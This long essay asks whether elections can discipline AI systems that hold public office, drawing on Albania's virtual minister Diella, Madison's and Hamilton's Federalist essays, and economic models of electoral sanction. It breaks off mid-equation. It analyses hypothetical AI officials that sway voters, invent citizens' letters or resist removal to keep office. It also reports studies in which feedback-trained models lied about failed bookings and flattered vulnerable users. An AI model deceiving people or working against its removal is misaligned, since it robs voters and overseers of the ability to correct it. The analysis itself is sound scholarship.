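# Dependence on the people as a control on AI officials who can shape public opinion

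## The control Madison named and what an AI official is

Dependence on the people is James Madison's name for the hold that citizens have over officials who need their consent to gain and keep office. Madison, a framer of the United States Constitution, used the phrase in a 1788 newspaper essay urging New Yorkers to support that constitution. All elected governments rely on some version of this control. The question here is whether it would still work on a new kind of official, namely an artificial intelligence (AI) system that exercises public power and can also argue with the voters who judge it or shape what they find out.

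Madison wrote in *The Federalist 51* that when people govern other people, the government must first be able to control the governed, and then something must oblige it to control itself. To oblige the government to control itself, Madison relied first on dependence on the people, which he called the “primary controul”. Since history showed that this was not enough by itself, he added “auxiliary precautions”, meaning checks inside the government.

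Most of the essay is about the precautions. Madison would separate the departments of government, split the legislature into two branches, divide power again between the states and the union, and give each office-holder the means and the motive to resist the others. These checks supplement the vote, but they also depend on it. Madison thought that, in principle, the members of every department should draw their authority from the people “through channels, having no communication whatever with one another”, though he allowed exceptions. The offices are rivals partly because separate choices put different people in them. A single persuader that reached the voters in all of those channels would therefore weaken both the primary control and some of the auxiliary ones.

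Officials depend on the people when the people choose who holds an office and the office-holder loses the post unless they periodically renew that choice. Madison's remarks on judges show that the dependence comes mainly from the need for renewal. Permanent tenure, he wrote, “must soon destroy all sense of dependence on the authority conferring them”. Madison accepted that for the courts, where the first concern was to find people with unusual qualifications. An AI that voters installed once, with no date for reconsidering, would be as independent of them as those judges, and it might hold executive power.

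Madison also doubted that a hereditary or self-appointed authority could reliably protect a minority from the majority. He called this protection “a precarious security”, because a power independent of society can just as well adopt the majority's unjust aims or turn against both sides. His objection is relevant to any proposal to give an AI public office on the ground that it has no allegiance to any group.

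### The control as a loop

It helps to break the control into steps.

1. The official acts.
2. The public learns what the official did.
3. The public judges it.
4. The public votes.
5. The official stays or goes.

The fifth step leads back to the first, since whoever now holds the office acts knowing that another vote is coming. Removal can improve government either because the incumbent wants to avoid it or because a better official takes over, and the two effects place different demands on an AI. Both effects depend on the middle steps. If the public never learns of a bad decision, or learns of it and comes to admire it for bad reasons, the vote still takes place but doesn't control the official.

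Human officials have always interfered with the middle steps of the loop, through secrecy and propaganda among other means, and Madison worried in *Federalist 49* about officials able to sway their own judges. An AI official is unusual in how many of the steps one system could affect. The first step is the official's own conduct, which the loop exists to govern. A system that answers citizens' questions on the state's behalf also affects what they learn. It can defend its record while they are making up their minds, and encourage some of them to vote but not others. If a ministry's daily work has come to depend on the system, the winners of the election may be unable to switch it off. This does not show that an AI would do these things, or do them well, but these are the steps to examine. The discussion follows the loop, starting with how the prospect of removal at the fifth step motivates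 the official's conduct at the first.

### Two forms of AI official

In this report, an AI official is an AI system that exercises public power, either by holding an office in its own name or by advising a human officeholder who routinely follows its advice. If a minister asks a chatbot for drafts but often discards them, the chatbot is an assistant, not an official. A rough test is whether the minister's decisions would change if only the advice changed.

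If an AI holds the office, voters can in principle remove it, provided that the office is elective or that someone who answers to voters can dismiss its holder. If a human holds the office and follows an AI's advice, voters can directly remove only the human. The next minister may well keep the system, so voters could replace three ministers in a row and get the same decisions from all of them. To remove the AI, they would need to know that it was there, elect a candidate who promised to stop using it, and have that promise kept. An AI adviser is likely to be both more common than an AI officeholder and harder to notice, because using one requires no decree or announcement.

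In November 2026, AI companies quarrelled publicly over how much of either people should accept. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, think humanity will and often should hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as having said of “life-critical, safety-critical cases” that “we really want to turn it over”; Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had written that “we should not be okay with a ‘handover’ of society to AI”. Amodei called it “absurd” to suggest that he favoured surrendering free will and said society should “never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency ...”, according to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*,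 while Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual handover a “terrible idea”.

Amodei's defence relied on a distinction between an AI that governs and an AI that completes a particular task, such as driving a car. In a longer extract from the same post, printed in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he wrote that the argument against autocracy applies “word for word against governance by AI”. The distinction is partly sound, but much of government consists of particular tasks. Awarding a public contract is a task that an AI might complete from beginning to end, and it is also an exercise of public power. Albania's government chose this task for its AI minister.

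### Diella, Albania's virtual minister

Diella began in January 2025 as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the state's portal for documents and services. The National Agency for Information Society built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Pérez (2026) in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*. In August 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, raised the idea of an AI minister, or even an AI prime minister. A month later he presented Diella as the official responsible for fighting corruption in public procurement, according to Newsit's *Αγωγή στον Ράμα κάνει η ηθοποιός πίσω από την ψηφιακή «υπουργό»*.

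Rama said that Diella would manage and award all public tenders, and that Albania would become a country where tenders were wholly free of corruption. Reporter.gr noted at the time, in *Ράμα*, that the government gave no details of how humans would oversee the system or how it would guard against manipulation. Rama based his case for the appointment on independence. He told the *New York Times* in January 2026 that technology has no friends, accepts no coffee and fears no reprisals, and that Albania is a country of cousins. Ta Nea repeated the remarks in *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026). Such independence is appealing where bribery and family ties decide contracts, but removal from office is also a kind of reprisal, so an official who fears no reprisals has no reason to fear removal.

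Two presidential decrees of September 2025, one appointing the prime minister and the other the cabinet, made Rama responsible for setting up and running Diella, the virtual minister. Thirty-nine deputies of the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to strike those provisions down. The Court refused by a majority on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November. It found that Diella is an AI platform for processing data faster in procurement and tendering, with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently, and that the decrees did not make it a member of the cabinet. It also found that using such a tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace a public power, and that officials remain responsible for anything they do through it, as the Albanian outlet 24 Orë reported in *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026).

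The Court also set general conditions for AI in public administration. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) lists among them human oversight, a way to suspend a system when someone may have manipulated its data, and a rule that technology is no excuse for escaping accountability. These are auxiliary precautions in Madison's sense. They operate inside the state and do not depend on what voters think of Diella.

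As ATV stressed in *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke*, the Court held only that it had no jurisdiction on the grounds available to the deputies, not that the appointment was constitutional. Because Diella is a program and not a person, the rules on who may be a minister and what other posts a minister may hold do not apply to it, according to the passages of the judgment quoted in *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026). Oddly, the government may therefore go on calling Diella a minister because it is not legally one. Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented. In their view, the office of minister requires a natural person who bears political and legal responsibility, and the government could not pass off the title as a matter of image.

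The government has also scaled back its own description of Diella. At the United Nations in September 2026, Rama spoke of an AI “instrument”, in the wording of Zëri's report, *Rama* (2026). In Paris that November, he described procurement run entirely by AI as a goal for Albania, as 24 Orë reported in *Inteligjenca Artificiale do të jetë ndryshim loje* (2026). So more than a year after the announcement, Diella was not awarding all public tenders. Formally, human officials award them with Diella's help. Whether Diella counts as an advisory AI official depends on how often those officials depart from what the platform gives them, which a ruling on legal responsibility cannot establish.

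Diella does speak in public, however. Its avatar appeared in a speech to parliament, carried by broadcasters around the world, that answered critics who thought it unfit for office because it is not human. In a video message of mid-November 2026, still under the title of minister, the avatar presented a new model of centralised procurement. According to the script, the prime minister had asked for Diella's presence, and its new task was to contribute to procurement reform. The script also gives a figure of about 20,000 interactions a day for the latest version of the assistant, according to 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*. That is a lot for a country of some 2.3 million people, even if many of the interactions come from the same users. The figure doesn't show that Diella has changed anyone's mind about the government, but the system through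 which citizens obtain their documents has the same face and voice as the minister who promotes the government's procurement policy.

Diella's face and voice belong to the actor Anila Bisha, who is suing for one million euros over their use. Bisha says her contract covered only the assistant on e-Albania and expired at the end of 2025. The suit names the cabinet, the prime minister, a private company and the agency that built the system, Newsit reports, and a government spokesperson called it unreasonable but welcomed a court decision. Ta Nea reported in March 2026 that an administrative court in Tirana had refused to suspend Diella immediately but let the main case proceed. Bisha told Reuters that people in the street now call her Diella and believe they are talking to a member of the government, so some people evidently miss the distinction on which the Constitutional Court relied.

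Investigators are looking into an alleged scheme to rig tenders at the agency, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). Sula's *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption* (2026) goes further, describing the virtual minister as a smokescreen for the diversion of public money. The investigation concerns the people who made Diella, and the allegations are unproven. Still, it weakens the argument that a machine is incorruptible because it has no relatives to favor, since the people who build and maintain it do.

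At the end of 2026, the decrees remain in force, the government still uses the title, and the Constitutional Court regards Diella as a tool for which the prime minister is responsible. Albanian voters can control Diella only indirectly, by electing the parliament that supports or removes the prime minister. The indirectness alone is no objection, because voters control every minister in a parliamentary system in a similar way. But a human minister has a career to protect and can be blamed and dismissed by the prime minister, and there is no such person between the prime minister and Diella.

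Albanians have also not yet had a general election in which to judge the AI minister, because they elected the present parliament in May 2025, three months before Rama first raised the idea. When they do, a single vote will have to cover Diella and everything else the government has done, including its progress towards the European Union membership Rama promised by 2030. A voter who wants membership but not the virtual minister cannot express both preferences on the ballot. A defeat for Rama would not in itself remove the platform, because his successor would still have to decide to stop using it.

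## Madison's own account of officials who can sway their judges

When Albanians next vote, they will be judging a government whose virtual minister also talks to them. Madison considered voters in roughly that position in *The Federalist 49*, a few days before he named dependence on the people as the primary control on government. He argued that one particular appeal to the people would fail because the officials being judged would have more influence with the public than their accusers. He was writing about elected legislators, but his reasons concern influence in general, and most of them can be tested against the case of an AI official.

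### Jefferson's convention

The appeal was Thomas Jefferson's idea. *Jefferson's Draft Virginia Constitution of 1783* divided the state's government into three branches and offered a remedy if one of them overstepped. Any two branches could order the counties to elect a convention if each agreed, by two thirds of its whole membership, that a convention was necessary to alter the constitution or correct breaches of it.

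Madison agreed that all public power comes from the people and that, since the branches are equals, none of them can settle where its own powers stop and another's begin. He wanted to keep a road to the people's decision open for “certain great and extraordinary occasions”. But he thought routine appeals to the people would fail to keep each branch in its place, and his objections grew more serious as he went on. The first, a technical one, was that if the legislature won over one of the other branches, or even a third of its members, the remaining branch would have no partner to call the convention. Next, frequent appeals would draw attention to the government's defects and weaken the respect that institutions gain with age. He observed that people hold an opinion more firmly when they think more people share it. He also feared the passions these contests would arouse. Americans had written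 their existing constitutions under the pressure of a common danger and with unusual confidence in their leaders, and he did not expect those conditions to return.

His greatest objection was that the contest would be unequal. In a republic the legislature was the branch most likely to overreach, so the executive and the judges would usually be the ones appealing. Few people knew them personally. Judges held permanent posts and were removed from popular feeling, while executives attracted jealousy and their conduct was easy to portray badly. Legislators were numerous, lived all over the country, and had relatives and friends among its most influential people. The public also regarded them as the guardians of its rights. They would therefore plead their case best, and they would probably also decide it, since the influence that had won them seats in the legislature would win them seats in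 the convention. Jefferson's clause supports this, because it gave each county as many delegates to the convention as it sent to the assembly, chosen in the same manner.

Pennsylvania had already tried something similar. Its Council of Censors met in 1783 and 1784, partly to inquire whether the legislature and the executive had encroached on each other. Madison noted in *The Federalist 50* that several of the council's leading members had served in those branches during the years under review, and had backed or opposed the measures they were now judging. Two had been vice-presidents of the state, and the essay's modern editors count fourteen former assemblymen. The council split into two fixed parties, with the same members on opposite sides of every question, however minor or unrelated. Madison took this as a sign that they had voted from passion, since people who reason coolly about many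 separate questions will disagree with their usual allies on some of them. He allowed that one experiment in a state so divided might not be conclusive, although he plainly thought it was.

### The advantages of an AI that people already consult

Jefferson's draft capped the lower house at 300 delegates, who could talk to only so many constituents. An AI system that millions of people consult every day has no such limit. It can be present in many households at once, and people turn to it as soon as they have a question. Rama argued for appointing an AI because it has no relatives. But if reporters, lawyers and teachers consult it too, it can reach the public through the people whom others listen to, much as Madison's legislators did.

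Voters trusted legislators because guarding the public's rights was their job. People come to trust an assistant for other reasons, such as its getting their tax form right, and they may or may not extend that trust to what it tells them about a minister. If they do, the AI has an advantage that the legislators lacked. A legislator defending the legislature was visibly a party to the dispute, so his neighbours could discount what he said. But someone who asks an assistant for a fact about what a ministry did last year may not realise that the ministry's own system is supplying it.

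The parallel is weakest where Madison's legislators become judges of their own conduct, because an AI has no vote and no seat in any convention. Still, Madison considered barring everyone who had recently held office from the body that reviewed their conduct, and he doubted that it would help much, because the seats would go to less able people from the same parties, elected with the same backing. Denying an AI a vote has a similar limitation if many voters have asked it what to think of the charges against it.

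An AI official would also combine advantages that Madison found in different branches. He thought executives made poor advocates because they were little known and widely resented. An AI official would usually exercise executive power, but it might be as familiar to citizens as a local representative. A system that scores tenders and never talks to anyone would not combine these advantages, and would be closer to Madison's judges, who were remote and easy to attack. The danger arises only if the AI that governs and the AI that people consult are the same system, or favour the same side for some other reason, perhaps because one company or ministry controls both.

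The comparison is weakest on rivalry. Madison's legislators were many people with ambitions of their own, and he thought the executive might sometimes be rescued because “a strong party among themselves” could change sides. A million conversations with one AI system may all draw on the same model and instructions, leaving no faction to defect. Competing systems from different companies could restore some of the rivalry, but only if they differed on the question at issue. However, a single system may be easier to inspect than a legislature, and it may not have the desire to stay in office that legislators usually have.

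Madison's observation about the Council of Censors suggests one way to look for a common influence on voters. If voters who used to disagree in varied ways begin to agree on unrelated questions, they may be relying on the same source. Their agreement would not show that the source was wrong, since people also agree when the evidence is good.

### The flagrancy test

Madison admitted that the public might be less inclined to take the legislature's side if its abuses were “so flagrant and so sudden, as to admit of no specious colouring”, meaning that nobody could make them look innocent. He mentioned two other circumstances that might have the same effect, a split within the legislature and an executive who happened to be a popular favourite. Those depend on who is in politics at the time, while flagrancy depends on what the official did and how people find out about it.

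One can draw a test from this exception. Voters can still judge an influential official when they can recognise an abuse from evidence the official does not control, before they have come to accept an innocent explanation of it. Both of Madison's adjectives matter to this test, because voters can see a flagrant act without help, and a sudden one leaves the official little time to prepare an excuse and stands out against what people remember of the month before.

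If an AI minister stopped paying pensions, pensioners would know within weeks, whatever the minister told them. But suppose it awards a thousand contracts a year and steers twenty to a favoured firm, each time with scores that look defensible. No single award is flagrant, and the scheme may have grown slowly from two contracts. Only someone with access to most of the files and the skill to score them again could see the pattern. Only the first abuse meets Madison's test, although the second might cost the public more in the end. Elections can therefore restrain some kinds of misconduct by an AI official but do very little about others.

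Whether an act admits of false colouring depends partly on the official's skill at persuasion, a weakness in the test that Madison had less cause to worry about. A more persuasive official can explain away acts that would have ruined a clumsy one, so the exception shrinks as officials become more persuasive. Probably no official could excuse stopping pensions, but a persuasive enough one might be able to excuse postponing an election.

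Madison did not think that even a flagrant abuse would lead the public to a good verdict. He wrote that the decision could still “never be expected to turn on the true merits of the question”, because existing parties and prominent people would be caught up in it. He thought the public would judge by passion, when its reason ought to control the government. Passing the test removes one large source of bias from the public's decision but leaves the ordinary ones in place.

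Madison was not attacking ordinary elections, as the political scientist Colleen Sheehan (2005) points out in *Public Opinion and the Formation of Civic Character in Madison's Republican Theory*, and he relied on them two essays later. Sheehan says that he opposed direct appeals to the people only for drafting or changing a constitution. That is slightly too narrow, since in *Federalist 50* he said that he was considering such appeals as a way to enforce the constitution, leaving aside their use in altering it. He rejected asking voters to police the boundaries of power between officials when one side had so much influence over them. His reasoning still bears on elections, because by his own account the legislators' influence over the convention was the same influence that had got them elected.

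### Flatterers, and officials who resist the public

Alexander Hamilton, who wrote *The Federalist* with Madison and John Jay under the shared name Publius, was more concerned with flattery. In *The Federalist 71*, he argued that a president's term should be long enough to let him risk being unpopular. The "deliberate sense of the community" should govern its officials, he wrote, but they need not yield to every passing impulse, least of all to impulses created by men "who flatter their prejudices to betray their interests". He thought the people usually want the public good but sometimes mistake how to get it. He found it remarkable that they went wrong so seldom, given how many parasites and sycophants surrounded them, some of whom sought their confidence without deserving it.

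AI researchers also use the term sycophancy for a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Hamilton's flatterers worked in public, so one who promised cheap bread in the towns and high grain prices in the country risked each audience learning what he had told the other. An assistant that talks to each citizen privately runs less of that risk. It could encourage opposite prejudices in two neighbours, and both would find it sensible.

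Hamilton's remedy was an official willing to resist the people when their inclinations run against their interests. He wrote that those they have appointed should then withstand the "temporary delusion" and allow time for cooler reflection. An AI official would be misusing this passage if it cited it whenever it overruled the public. Hamilton's official risks the people's displeasure and faces them again within four years. The delay is meant to let them reconsider, and an official that used it to secretly influence their opinions would defeat that purpose.

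Hamilton viewed open persuasion differently, and expected a president to use his time in office to convince the community that his measures were right and to earn its goodwill. He also warned that a legislature with influence over the people might use it to prevent the re-election of an honest executive who had resisted its schemes. An AI adviser with the same influence could get a minister voted out for no longer taking its advice, and the voters would believe they had dismissed a bad minister.

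### When a government may influence opinion

If officials may argue their case, there must be some point at which they have to stop and obey. Madison tried to locate that point in *Public Opinion*, a short essay published in the National Gazette in December 1791. He wrote that public opinion is “the real sovereign” in every free government, and that the government must obey it once it is fixed but may influence it before then. He gave no rule for telling when an opinion has become fixed, and an official with a strong interest in the answer will be tempted to conclude that it has not.

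Madison also argued in the essay that the larger a country is, the harder it is to find out what its people think and the easier it is to counterfeit their opinion. Once people believe they know the general opinion, the country's size makes them respect it more and feel less significant beside it. His earlier remark in *Federalist 49* explains why a counterfeit would work. If people's confidence in an opinion depends on how many others they suppose hold it, then a false report of the majority's view strengthens those who already agree and makes the rest doubt themselves, so the reported majority can become a real one. An AI official could bring this about by writing thousands of letters in the names of invented citizens, or by telling each person who asked that most people were satisfied.

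Madison's remedy was communication. Good roads, internal trade, a free press, newspapers that circulated among the whole people, and representatives who travelled to and from every district in effect made a large country smaller. It is unclear whether AI assistants would do the same. An assistant that translates and summarises what citizens say to one another would. One that answers in their place would do the opposite, because two people who question it separately may have no text in common, while people who read the same newspaper can at least argue about the same article.

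Scholars disagree about how far Madison wanted government to shape opinion. Sheehan (2004), in *Madison v. Hamilton*, argues that he wanted leaders and educated people to teach the public as well as obey it. On this reading, citizens form public opinion slowly, through long discussion to which statesmen and writers contribute, and once it settles it directs the government. Sheehan contrasts this with Hamilton's view, influenced by the French finance minister Jacques Necker, that public opinion is mainly the public's confidence in its government, which a good administration sets out to win. Gibson (2005), in *Veneration and Vigilance*, denies that Madison wanted government to improve its citizens' character. Gibson argues that Madison defended the sovereignty of public opinion as a way for citizens to watch and influence their representatives across a large country, and that he trusted the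 free flow of ideas to bring out political truth.

Madison's 1791 essay gives Sheehan some support, because he says outright in it that government may influence unsettled opinion. But Sheehan also cites the essay for the claim that a country's size makes it difficult for a faction to counterfeit public opinion, whereas Madison wrote that size makes counterfeiting less difficult. This matters for AI because, on his wording, a large electorate offers no protection against counterfeit public opinion.

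Neither reading would justify a single AI as the nation's teacher. In Sheehan's reading, Madison relied on many teachers, including writers, newspapers, state governments and travelling representatives, and expected citizens to answer back. An AI official could take part in that exchange on the same terms as a minister who publishes an article. But if it carried on most of the exchange itself, the public opinion it obeyed would be largely its own work, a problem the political scientist Charles Lindblom later called circularity. This would also resemble the view Sheehan attributes to Hamilton, in which a capable administration provides good results and the public's role is to feel confident in it.

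### What the right to elect depends on

By 1800 Madison faced a government that was punishing opinion as well as influencing it. The Sedition Act of July 1798 made it a crime to publish false, scandalous and malicious writing against the government, either house of Congress or the president with intent to bring them into contempt or disrepute. The penalty was a fine of up to $2,000 and up to two years in prison. Americans elected the whole House of Representatives twice and a president once before the Act expired in March 1801.

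In his *Report on the Virginia Resolutions*, Madison argued that the value of the right to elect depends on voters knowing the candidates' “comparative merits and demerits”, and therefore on equal freedom to examine and discuss every candidate. The Sedition Act destroyed that equality by shielding those in office from criticism while leaving their challengers exposed to it. This gave those in power an undue advantage in staying there, even though nobody had tampered with the ballots.

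Defenders of the Act replied that it punished only falsehood and that writers could escape punishment by proving their claims true. Madison answered that even plain facts are hard to prove in court, and that the opinions and conjectures that make up much of political criticism cannot be proved there at all. The requirement of malicious intent did not protect critics either, because anyone who exposes a bad official intends to bring that official into disrepute. The law would therefore protect the worst officials most, since the more an official deserved exposure, the more certain the critic's intent would be and the more eagerly the government would prosecute.

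An AI official could produce the same inequality without threatening anyone. Suppose a government's assistant follows a responsible-sounding rule against repeating unproven accusations. It could say little about the alleged tender-rigging at the agency that built Diella until a court had ruled, which might be after the election. If it applied the rule less strictly to the opposition, because no ministry had a reason to keep the opposition's alleged failings out of its answers, voters would again be comparing a candidate shielded from accusations with one exposed to them. Even if applied evenly, the rule would favour those in office, since they have more recent conduct to investigate.

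Yet the Federalists, who had passed the Sedition Act, lost the 1800 election to Madison's Republicans while the Act was still in force, in what Sheehan calls a decisive victory. Many things decided that election, so it cannot show that such laws are harmless. But the Act was an abuse that came close to passing Madison's own test. Anyone could read the statute, and the Virginia legislature, which did not answer to Congress, could publish a report against it. When an AI assistant leaves certain complaints out of its answers, critics have no such text to quote unless someone outside the government collects enough of those answers to show what is missing.

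## Why the prospect of removal disciplines an official, and whether it disciplines an AI

Voters turned the Federalists out in 1800, but by then the government had already prosecuted critics under the Sedition Act. The prospect of removal can prevent misconduct only if officials expect misconduct to lead to removal and want to avoid it. This deterrent effect of elections is called the sanction, and since the 1970s economists and political scientists have tried to work out how much officials must care about removal for it to work. An AI official is a hard case because it may not care about removal at all, or may care so much that it tries to sway voters instead of improving its conduct.

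### The sanction model

Barro (1973), in *The Control of Politicians*, assumed that politicians act in their own interest. The officeholder in his model gains privately from a large budget, because contractors whom the government overpays return some of the money as campaign contributions, lecture fees or promises of a job. Voters want a smaller budget, so they set a limit and re-elect the officeholder only if spending stays under it. They can't always set the limit as low as they would like, because if it is too low, the officeholder will spend freely for one term and then leave office.

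A simplified version has three quantities. Let r be what an official can gain now by misbehaving, V the value of holding office later, and d a number between 0 and 1 that discounts V because it lies in the future. An official who misbehaves gets r and loses office, while one who behaves gives up r and keeps dV. A self-interested official therefore behaves when

dV ≥ r.

The threat of removal disciplines officials only if office is worth keeping. Barro concluded that the public should generally pay politicians more than the minimum needed to fill the post, since someone who would do equally well elsewhere loses nothing by being removed. Acemoglu (2017), in *Political Economy Lectures 8 and 9*, describes this as giving politicians just enough rents, meaning income beyond what the job requires, for the threat of dismissal to restrain them. The threat does not restrain a politician who is about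 to retire, though Barro thought parties might do so by rewarding good service with later appointments.

In Barro's model, voters could see what the government was doing. In Ferejohn's (1986) *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, they see only results, which depend partly on the official's effort and partly on luck. Voters re-elect the incumbent if results reach a certain standard. If the standard is too high, an incumbent facing bad conditions gives up on re-election and stops trying. If it is too low, the incumbent can meet it with little effort. Ferejohn thought the best standard stayed the same from term to term, but Gieczewski and Li (2023), in a comment with the same title, showed that voters get more effort early on if the standard becomes more lenient over time.

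Ferejohn also showed that control weakens when a defeated incumbent can expect to return to office, as in a two-party system, because the incumbent then loses less by being defeated. An AI adviser that every new minister keeps is an extreme case, since it loses nothing when a minister is defeated.

Divided voters have even less control. If each voter looks only at their own share of the benefits, the incumbent can rely on whichever majority demands the least, and voters will keep lowering their demands to be part of it until they demand nothing. Ferejohn's remedy was for voters to judge the incumbent by overall results. That may be harder to keep up when an AI official deals with citizens one at a time and each citizen knows mainly about their own treatment.

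### What persuasion does to the threat

In the simple condition, misconduct always costs the official the next election. Barro also assumed that incumbents had no control over how elections were conducted. Suppose instead that an official who misbehaves still wins with probability p, perhaps by talking voters round. Misbehaving is now worth r + pdV, and behaving is still worth dV, so the official behaves when

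dV(1 − p) ≥ r.

Persuasion can remove the deterrent without guaranteeing that an official stays in office. Let dV = 10 be the value of keeping office, r = 4 the immediate gain from misbehaving, and p the chance of keeping office after misbehaving. When p is 0.3, misbehaving is worth 4 + 3 = 7, less than the 10 from behaving. At p = 0.6 the two are equal. If persuasion raises p to 0.7, misbehaving is worth 11, and the official misbehaves even though voters still remove such officials three times in ten.

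Good officials sometimes lose too. If an official who behaves wins with probability q, the condition becomes dV(q − p) ≥ r, so the incentive to behave depends on how much a good record improves the odds of winning. Persuasion that raises q and p equally doesn't change this incentive. But q may already be close to 1, which leaves p more room to rise. If persuasion raises q from 0.9 to 1 and p from 0.3 to 0.7, the gap shrinks from 0.6 to 0.3, and an official for whom r is between 0.3dV and 0.6dV switches from behaving to misbehaving.

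Persuasion experiments measure how much people change, so their results can't be used directly as p, the chance of winning. A shift of two percentage points can decide a close election but make no difference in a safe one.

### The indifferent AI and the interested AI

If V is zero for an AI, the condition fails whenever r is above zero, and the AI loses nothing by being removed. Human officials in their last permitted term are roughly comparable, because they can't be re-elected however well they do. The University of Chicago Center for Effective Government concludes, in a summary of research, that term limits weaken officials' incentive to work hard and please voters. But these officials usually still have a reputation and a later career to think about, and an AI may have neither.

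Now suppose V is large. Doubling dV from 10 to 20 raises the highest safe value of p from 0.6 to 0.8, so the sanction still deters misbehavior after more persuasion. But it also doubles the value of persuasion to an official that misbehaves, since raising p by ten percentage points is now worth 2 instead of 1. For a human politician, campaigning takes money and time that may cancel the gain. An AI that already talks to most citizens every day could need very little of either.

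V can be positive even if an AI does not enjoy power. In *The Politician and the Judge*, Maskin and Tirole assume that politicians want to leave a legacy as well as hold office. An AI instructed to halve hospital waiting times over ten years could have a similar motive. Removal in the third year would prevent it from finishing, so staying in office would be useful to it even if nobody had designed it to value office.

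A designer could try to choose an intermediate V, large enough to make the AI careful but too small to make persuasion worthwhile. The designer would have to know r and p in advance, and r differs from one decision to the next. A V that suits one contract could be wrong for the next if that contract is worth a thousand times as much.

A better reply is that an AI need not have a politician's motives. Developers could train it to serve the public well and to accept removal. In the model, r and V would then both be zero, so the AI would gain nothing by misbehaving and lose nothing by leaving. It would behave well even if the government cancelled the next election. This would be welcome, as it is in a human official who is honest when unwatched. But its good conduct would then depend on its training rather than the vote, so the public would be relying on whoever trained it and on evidence that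 the training had worked.

Partly succeeding in training an AI official to accept removal might be worse than failing. The threat of removal would not restrain an AI that had lost its interest in office but could still gain from misconduct, and an AI that kept some interest in office would still have a reason to persuade voters. Acceptance of removal is still valuable, even though it gives up removal as a sanction, because voters could then correct a mistake without a struggle.

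### Who loses when an AI is voted out

In *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians*, Fearon (1999) defines one party as accountable to another if the first is obliged to act on the second's behalf and the second can reward or punish the first for how it does so. An AI can be obliged to act on voters' behalf, but if removal doesn't punish it, voters have to punish someone else.

The obvious candidate is the politician who appointed it, in Diella's case the prime minister. He could lose his office, so he has a reason to supervise the system, but supervision helps only if he can recognise and correct its mistakes. He may also gain from its misconduct, if it steers contracts to his allies. And a persuasive system can defend him as easily as itself, so p affects his incentives too.

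The prospect of removal might instead discipline the developer. Ferejohn suggested thinking of parties as the real competitors for office, because they last indefinitely and can discipline their own politicians. A developer is in a similar position, since it outlasts each version of its system and can change the next one. It may also have contracts in several countries, which gives it more to lose than any minister. But citizens don't vote on developers, and the law may act against them slowly or not at all. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) points out that the public usually suffers the harm from problems such as disinformation, while the organisations that deploy the AI may have to answer for it only if a court finds them liable.

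Sanctioning the developer also creates a problem. A company that keeps its contract only while citizens are satisfied with its system has a strong incentive to train the system on their satisfaction.

### Training on approval

Training on approval adjusts a model to produce more of whatever people rated highly. If misleading people earns better ratings than helping them, training will favour misleading them, even if the model has no wish to stay in office and no idea that elections exist. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) uses the term "behavioural deception" for misleading output that arises from training or from how a system is built, and not from the pursuit of a goal that deception would serve.

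Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) produced the effect in an early experiment, described in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They took a small Llama model that its developer had already trained to be safe and repeatedly trained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the tool, and they tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the failure. The model learned to tell them that the booking had gone through, or to talk them out of the trip. In another task, it learned to agree with users' political views, however extreme.

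Williams and colleagues then made most of the users in a therapy setting hard to exploit. Even when only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from cues in their descriptions and gave them that encouragement, while behaving properly with everyone else. Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. When another AI filtered dishonest conversations out of the training data for the booking task, the model stopped lying about bookings but steered users away from making them. Because the researchers simulated all the users and chose their weaknesses, the experiment shows what this kind of training can do, but not how often it happens.

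El and Zou brought the method closer to elections. Two small models wrote campaign messages for candidates whose biographies came from a real database, and another AI played twenty different voters, who chose between pairs of messages. The models then trained on the winning messages. *Moloch's Bargain* reports as its main result that a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation, but its detailed results show that those two numbers come from different models. A Llama model gained 4.9 points in head-to-head contests, and the share of its messages containing disinformation rose from 5.1% to 6.4%, a relative increase of 26%. The 22% increase came from a Qwen model that gained 2.4 points. The absolute change is small in both cases, and the voters were simulated, but the increase still matters here because the training rewarded only winning votes.

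Evidence from real users is less dramatic. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that a user might come away with false beliefs, or with value judgements or actions that were not really their own. A severe risk of false beliefs, the most common kind, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe signs received a thumbs-up more often than average. This is a correlation, and it concerns potential harm, but it suggests that outside a simulation, too, users can approve of conversations that might harm them.

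Some developers have noticed the problem. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes improving a chatbot already in public use, reports that models predicting users' reactions were unsuitable as a direct training target. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common, so the predictions favoured flattery. The developers still used the predictions, but only as one of several scores for ranking answers.

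Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain when training on human preferences makes a model agree with users more. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, first learns a score s that predicts which answers people prefer, and then adjusts the model to get high scores. In the idealised case, an answer that the original model gave with probability π ends up with a probability proportional to

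π × e^(βs),

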